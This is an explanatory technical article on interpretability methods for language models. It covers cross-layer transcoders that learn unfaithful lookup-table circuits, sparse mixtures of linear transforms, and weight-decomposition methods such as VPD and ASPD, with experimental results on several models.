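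Real transcoders seem to miss much of the MLP's Jacobian. On Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared a public transcoder with the MLP's own neurons, keeping only the strongest and setting the rest to zero. This crude alternative needs no training, yet across the late layers it matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did. The neurons have an advantage because they are the MLP's own parts, but a transcoder trained to imitate the MLP should arguably do better.

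### A CLT that skips a step

A CLT has more freedom than an ordinary transcoder, because its features can write to the MLP outputs of later layers as well as their own. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows what can go wrong with a model that computes $(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$. XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Each input is $1$ or $-1$, and the researchers set the weights by hand so that the model works in two steps:

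1. Four neurons in layer 0 detect the ways in which a pair can differ: $e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1)$, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$, $g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1)$ and $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$.
2. One neuron in layer 1 combines them: $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$.

For $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$ and $d = 1$, both pairs differ. The layer 0 neurons give $e = 1$ and $h = 1$, and the layer 1 neuron gives $i = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If only one pair differs, the layer 0 outputs sum to 1 and $i$ is zero. Each of the nine values has its own dimension of the residual stream, so they don't overlap.

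The researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. Both reconstructed the model's activations perfectly. The per-layer transcoder for layer 1 read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and was active only when the answer was true, so it kept both steps.

The CLT had no active features in layer 1. It used eight features in layer 0 as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected that one of the pairs was equal and cancelled the corresponding values.

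The single feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - c + d - 3)$ can do this. It equals 1 for the input above and 0 for the other fifteen, so it can write $e = 1$ and $h = 1$ to the first MLP's output and $i = 1$ to the second's.

This CLT's graph would show the inputs causing the answer directly, with $e$ to $h$ as a side effect. In the model, the inputs affect the answer only through $e$ to $h$. If a researcher prevents layer 1 from reading layer 0's output, the model can no longer compute the answer, although the CLT's graph suggests that it could.

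### Why the loss favours skipping

In cross-layer superposition, a cross-layer transcoder's shorter description is a real simplification. But its training loss doesn't distinguish between a layer that repeats a feature and one that uses it to compute a new feature.

The usual penalty also increases only slightly when a feature writes to additional layers, because it uses the length of the single vector formed by joining the feature's directions for all layers. For nine directions of length 1, that length is $\sqrt{9} = 3$, while the sum of the separate lengths is 9. A TopK CLT doesn't penalise length, so once a feature is active, it can write to more layers with no added penalty. By contrast, an additional feature at a later layer always counts as another active feature.

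A shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same function, so skipping steps should require a larger dictionary. But the sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active at once, and a lookup table can have a huge number of entries while using only one on each input. The researchers accept that a table may become impossible to fit when there are far more than 16 possible inputs, which would force the CLT to keep some intermediate steps.

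### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

If the loss favours skipping, CLTs should do more of their computation in early layers than per-layer transcoders do. The researchers trained both on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer, and trained the per-layer transcoders jointly to keep the comparison fair. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, the number was similar across layers.

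One experiment used attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, built from public dictionaries. The input text was a mixture of memorised passages, prompts written for the experiment and ordinary text. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution to the answer accumulated roughly evenly over the layers. With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), nearly all of the contribution came from features in layers 0 and 1.

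Both results fit the theory, but they would also fit a CLT that works as intended. If the model keeps amplifying a feature from layer 1, a correct CLT represents it once, in layer 1, and attributes all its later effects to that layer. The strength of the pattern probably depends on training. In the CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained, for example, most middle layers had more active features than the average layer.

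A more specific case comes from the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma-2-2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with almost complete certainty. The two kinds of dictionary give different explanations:

- **Per-layer transcoders:** Two groups of late features combine. One promotes any form of "sell", such as "sold" or "sale", and depends partly on features for software licences. The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes another present-tense verb. So the model seems to use its general knowledge of grammar, with some memorisation on top.
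- **CLT:** A feature for "sell" and a feature for the commas in this particular list connect mostly to features in layers 0 and 1, which identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. The model seems to have memorised the passage without using any general grammar.

To test whether the verb-list features are general, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of those without. Giving the features a moderately negative strength made Gemma continue the licence with "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. They couldn't find a counterpart to these features in the CLT's graph.

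This is decent evidence that the CLT misses something that affects the output. It is weaker evidence that the graph from per-layer transcoders is right, because a direction can affect the output without being one of the model's own features. The researchers say that the CLT may be correct and that the intermediate structure may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. This particular CLT may also have missed a feature for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

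### Is correct behaviour on new inputs enough?

One critic of the CLT result said that faithfulness matters only if it affects predictions about new inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on inputs other than $1$ and $-1$. The lookup table fails such a test. For example, if $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the model computes $e = 2$ and $i = 2 - 1 = 1$. Four features like the one above, one for each true combination, all stay at zero, so the table gives $i = 0$.

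The researchers agree that a faithful replacement should behave like the model on new data, but they think faithfulness requires more than that. Two programs might both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, but an explanation of how one works would be false of the other.

Much of this disagreement goes away if the test includes changes inside the model as well as new inputs. Corrupting a carried digit would spoil the school method and has no equivalent in repeated addition. Similarly, disabling the AND neuron in layer 1 or cutting its inputs gives a result that the CLT's graph doesn't predict. Researchers who only want to forecast outputs can reasonably ignore the difference, but it matters to anyone who wants to edit the model or check whether it really carries out an intermediate calculation.

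### Checks and changes for CLTs

The most direct check is to block the later of two layers from receiving the earlier one's output. If both layers contribute to the same feature independently, the feature should remain. If the later layer uses the earlier one's output to compute something new, the result should change.

The check is easy in the toy model, where every value has its own dimension, and much harder in a language model, where features overlap. It would also give a positive result if the later layer merely amplifies what the earlier one wrote. The researchers suggest ruling this out by comparing directions, on the grounds that a layer that writes along a very different direction from its input is computing something new. But the crosscoder work on MLPs found features that seem to pass through an MLP with only their direction changed, so this test can also mislead.

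The researchers consider separate norms the most promising change to the training, but they hadn't tried them. Someone who had trained CLTs for Qwen 3 with separate norms reported informally that the number of active features in each layer hardly changed and that the penalty became harder to tune.

A calculation suggests why the effect might be small. Suppose a layer 0 feature of strength 1 writes a vector of length 1.41 to the first MLP's output, and the answer requires a vector of length 1 at the second MLP's output. Either the layer 0 feature writes both vectors, or a layer 1 feature writes the second.

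| Penalty | One feature writes both | Two features |
|---|---|---|
| Joint norm | 1.73 | 2.41 |
| Separate norms | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| tanh of joint norm | 0.94 | 1.65 |
| tanh of separate norms | 0.98 | 1.65 |

If the penalty is proportional to length, using separate norms removes the advantage of skipping but gives the correct answer no advantage either. With the tanh penalty that CLTs commonly use, one feature still incurs a much smaller penalty than two, whichever norm is used inside the tanh.

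Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. For an 80-layer model and a span of five layers, this would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240, so training would also take much less compute. A CLT could still skip steps within the span, and a feature that persists for 30 layers would need several copies. The researchers hadn't tested this either.

### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

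Transcoders and CLTs represent an MLP's output as a sum of fixed vectors, each scaled by a single number. If the MLP computes its output differently, they can only approximate it with many narrow features. For example, Anthropic's researchers found transcoder features for single facts of addition, such as a 6 and a 9 giving a last digit of 5. Other work suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically, so a simple transformation can add them.

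Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replace the MLP with a set of matrices (a MOLT), of which only a few are active on a token:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \sum_t s_t(\mathbf{h})\,M_t\,\mathbf{h} .$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the MLP's input and $s_t(\mathbf{h})$ is the strength of transform $t$. An encoder computes this strength as in a transcoder, but an active transform multiplies the input by a matrix $M_t$ instead of adding a fixed vector. The sparsity penalty weights each transform's strength by the size of its matrix.

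Suppose a model places the digits 0 to 9 on a circle, 36° apart. Adding 3 is then a rotation by 108°, which takes 4 (at 144°) to 7 (at 252°). One transform that is active when the model adds 3 works for all ten starting digits, so ten transforms cover every sum of two digits. A transcoder might need a hundred features, one for each pair of digits.

On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, MOLTs had a much lower error than transcoders with the same L0 and number of parameters. The smallest MOLT outperformed transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. These comparisons favor MOLTs because L0 counts a whole matrix as one active unit. Their matrices had ranks from 32 to 512, so a single transform can change the output along as many as 512 directions. Lindsey and colleagues also say that the largest transcoders may have been poorly tuned.

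"Sparse Mixtures of Linear Transforms" measured faithfulness by how closely each replacement's Jacobian matched the MLP's, but only on the 18-layer model, not on Haiku. MOLTs matched the Jacobian substantially better than transcoders with the same L0, and transcoders matched it less well as they grew. Part of MOLTs' advantage comes from their design, because a few active transforms can change the output along far more directions than the same number of transcoder features. The decline with size is more worrying. Larger transcoders reconstruct outputs better, so the decline suggests that lower error doesn't always mean a more faithful mechanism.

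MOLTs are harder to interpret than transcoders. People can usually tell when a transform is active, for example on full stops or Spanish text, but what it does to its input is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues had more success when they labelled the edges of attribution graphs with the transforms that carried them. Even then, some transforms seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform between a "France" feature and a "Paris" feature. A MOLT also has no features of its own, so the graph connects features from SAEs placed before and after the MLP. Any features that those SAEs merge or miss will be merged or missing in the graph.

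### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition doesn't train a substitute network. It splits the model's own weights into parts and looks for the few parts that matter on each input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, do this with a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices and a remainder:

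$$W = \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^\top + \Delta .$$

Each term $\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^\top$ is a subcomponent that reads its input along $\mathbf{v}_c$ and writes its output along $\mathbf{u}_c$. Training keeps the remainder $\Delta$ small. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition.

A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is on each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training pushes these numbers down so that the model needs as few subcomponents as possible. Another penalty discourages subcomponents that are necessary too often, since these may combine unrelated mechanisms.

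Removing any or all of the subcomponents that a token supposedly doesn't need, wholly or in part, must leave the output nearly unchanged. To encourage this, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$ that may take any value from $g_c$ to 1, and penalises the KL divergence between the resulting output and the original.

Requiring the output to stay the same whether or not unnecessary subcomponents are present rules out lookup tables. Suppose that part of a model passes on a two-dimensional vector unchanged, and that the data contain three input directions, 120° apart. A false decomposition could have one subcomponent, $\mathbf{u}_k\mathbf{u}_k^\top$, for each direction, with only the matching one counted as necessary for each input. The output is exactly right when the other two are removed. It is 1.5 times too long when all three are present, and has the wrong length and direction when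 only one of the other two is removed. The correct decomposition has one subcomponent for each of two perpendicular axes. For an input along one axis, the other axis's subcomponent outputs zero, so its presence makes no difference.

The requirement also covers subcomponents that cancel each other out. If one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5. VPD therefore has to count both as necessary.

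Nobody can test every combination of masks, so Bushnaq and colleagues use random masks and search for the ones that damage the output most. If one set of subcomponents passes these tests as an explanation of one input, and another set passes for a second input, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. An attribution graph for a single prompt isn't guaranteed to combine with others in this way.

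### Results on a small language model

The team decomposed 24 weight matrices, including the attention matrices, of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 were necessary on each token.

| Which subcomponents are present | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All of them, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 |
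| Necessary ones, and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 |
| Necessary ones only | 2.94 |

The original model had a loss of about 2.94 when it was 12% of the way through its training, so the necessary subcomponents leave out a good deal. Adding back random amounts of the supposedly unnecessary ones lowers the loss, which is further evidence of this.

VPD didn't split features the way dictionaries do. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available varied from half to four times the original. In per-layer transcoders and CLTs, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. At a given sparsity, VPD also preserved the model's predictions better than either, but this advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained with the same objective.

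VPD may add most on attention, because attribution graphs from CLTs hold attention fixed. Most of the attention subcomponents the team examined span several heads. In layer 1, for example, one pair of query and key subcomponents makes several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention.

VPD is still far from its goal, because some combinations of the subcomponents it treats as unnecessary matter a great deal. The search for damaging masks found a KL divergence from the original model of 0.83 after 20 steps, which is already large, and 25 after 160 steps.

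Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness may be too strict, because a search can exploit tiny interference effects that never matter in practice. They suggest requiring robustness only to changes a researcher might actually make, but admit they don't know which changes to include.

In one of their case studies, they looked for the subcomponents that lead the model to close an angle bracket in a mathematical expression. When they completely removed all the others, 14 subcomponents were enough to predict the bracket. When they instead applied damaging masks to the others, the same 14 failed entirely. If they had only tested removal, they would have accepted an explanation that leaves out most of the computation.

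The team also tried editing the model through a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as a colon. They changed its output so that the model would complete the emoticon with "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked as predicted. But a small adjustment to the same matrix, trained on 947 examples, worked better and had fewer side effects, and the team had chosen a task that suited their method.

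Bushnaq and colleagues' graphs of subcomponents are still attribution graphs. They show how strongly one subcomponent influences another but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone. The neurons' nonlinearities remain between the subcomponents, just as they do between SAE features, and the researchers have only begun to study these nonlinearities.

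### Larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies parameter decomposition to models with up to 8 billion parameters, though only to one weight matrix at a time in the larger ones. Its method, ASPD, also splits a matrix into parts that each read from one direction and write to one direction. But it decides which parts are active with a sparse encoder that has to reconstruct the model's activations too. ASPD learns from the matrix's own output and doesn't need an error signal from the end of the model. The paper shows that a transcoder is a special case of the same formula.

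Researchers tested how easily a language model could pick out the one text that didn't belong among examples for a component. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder version | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

VPD was at or near chance on the two larger models. Its creators developed it for decomposing a whole small model, so it might do better with more tuning, but Cao and colleagues found little improvement when they ignored weakly necessary components or added their own training signal. On Qwen-3-8B, removing ASPD components also affected the intended features more selectively than removing random ones. For a single target feature, it was 6.7 times as selective, compared with 0.9 times for VPD.

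GPT-2 small is the only model decomposed throughout, with 442,368 components across 72 matrices. Some of these components correspond to known steps in the task of completing "Mary and John" sentences. For example, a pair of query and key components belongs to the head whose output steers later heads away from one of the names. Removing this pair from the weights largely suppressed the head's usual attention.

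However, ASPD leaves out the loss terms that encourage components to stay valid when others are removed, because these terms had mixed or negative effects in the team's tests. In VPD, that requirement rules out lookup tables. ASPD's encoder also has to reconstruct activations sparsely, which brings back the incentive to merge red and square. A component could then become active for a combination that the model treats as two separate things.
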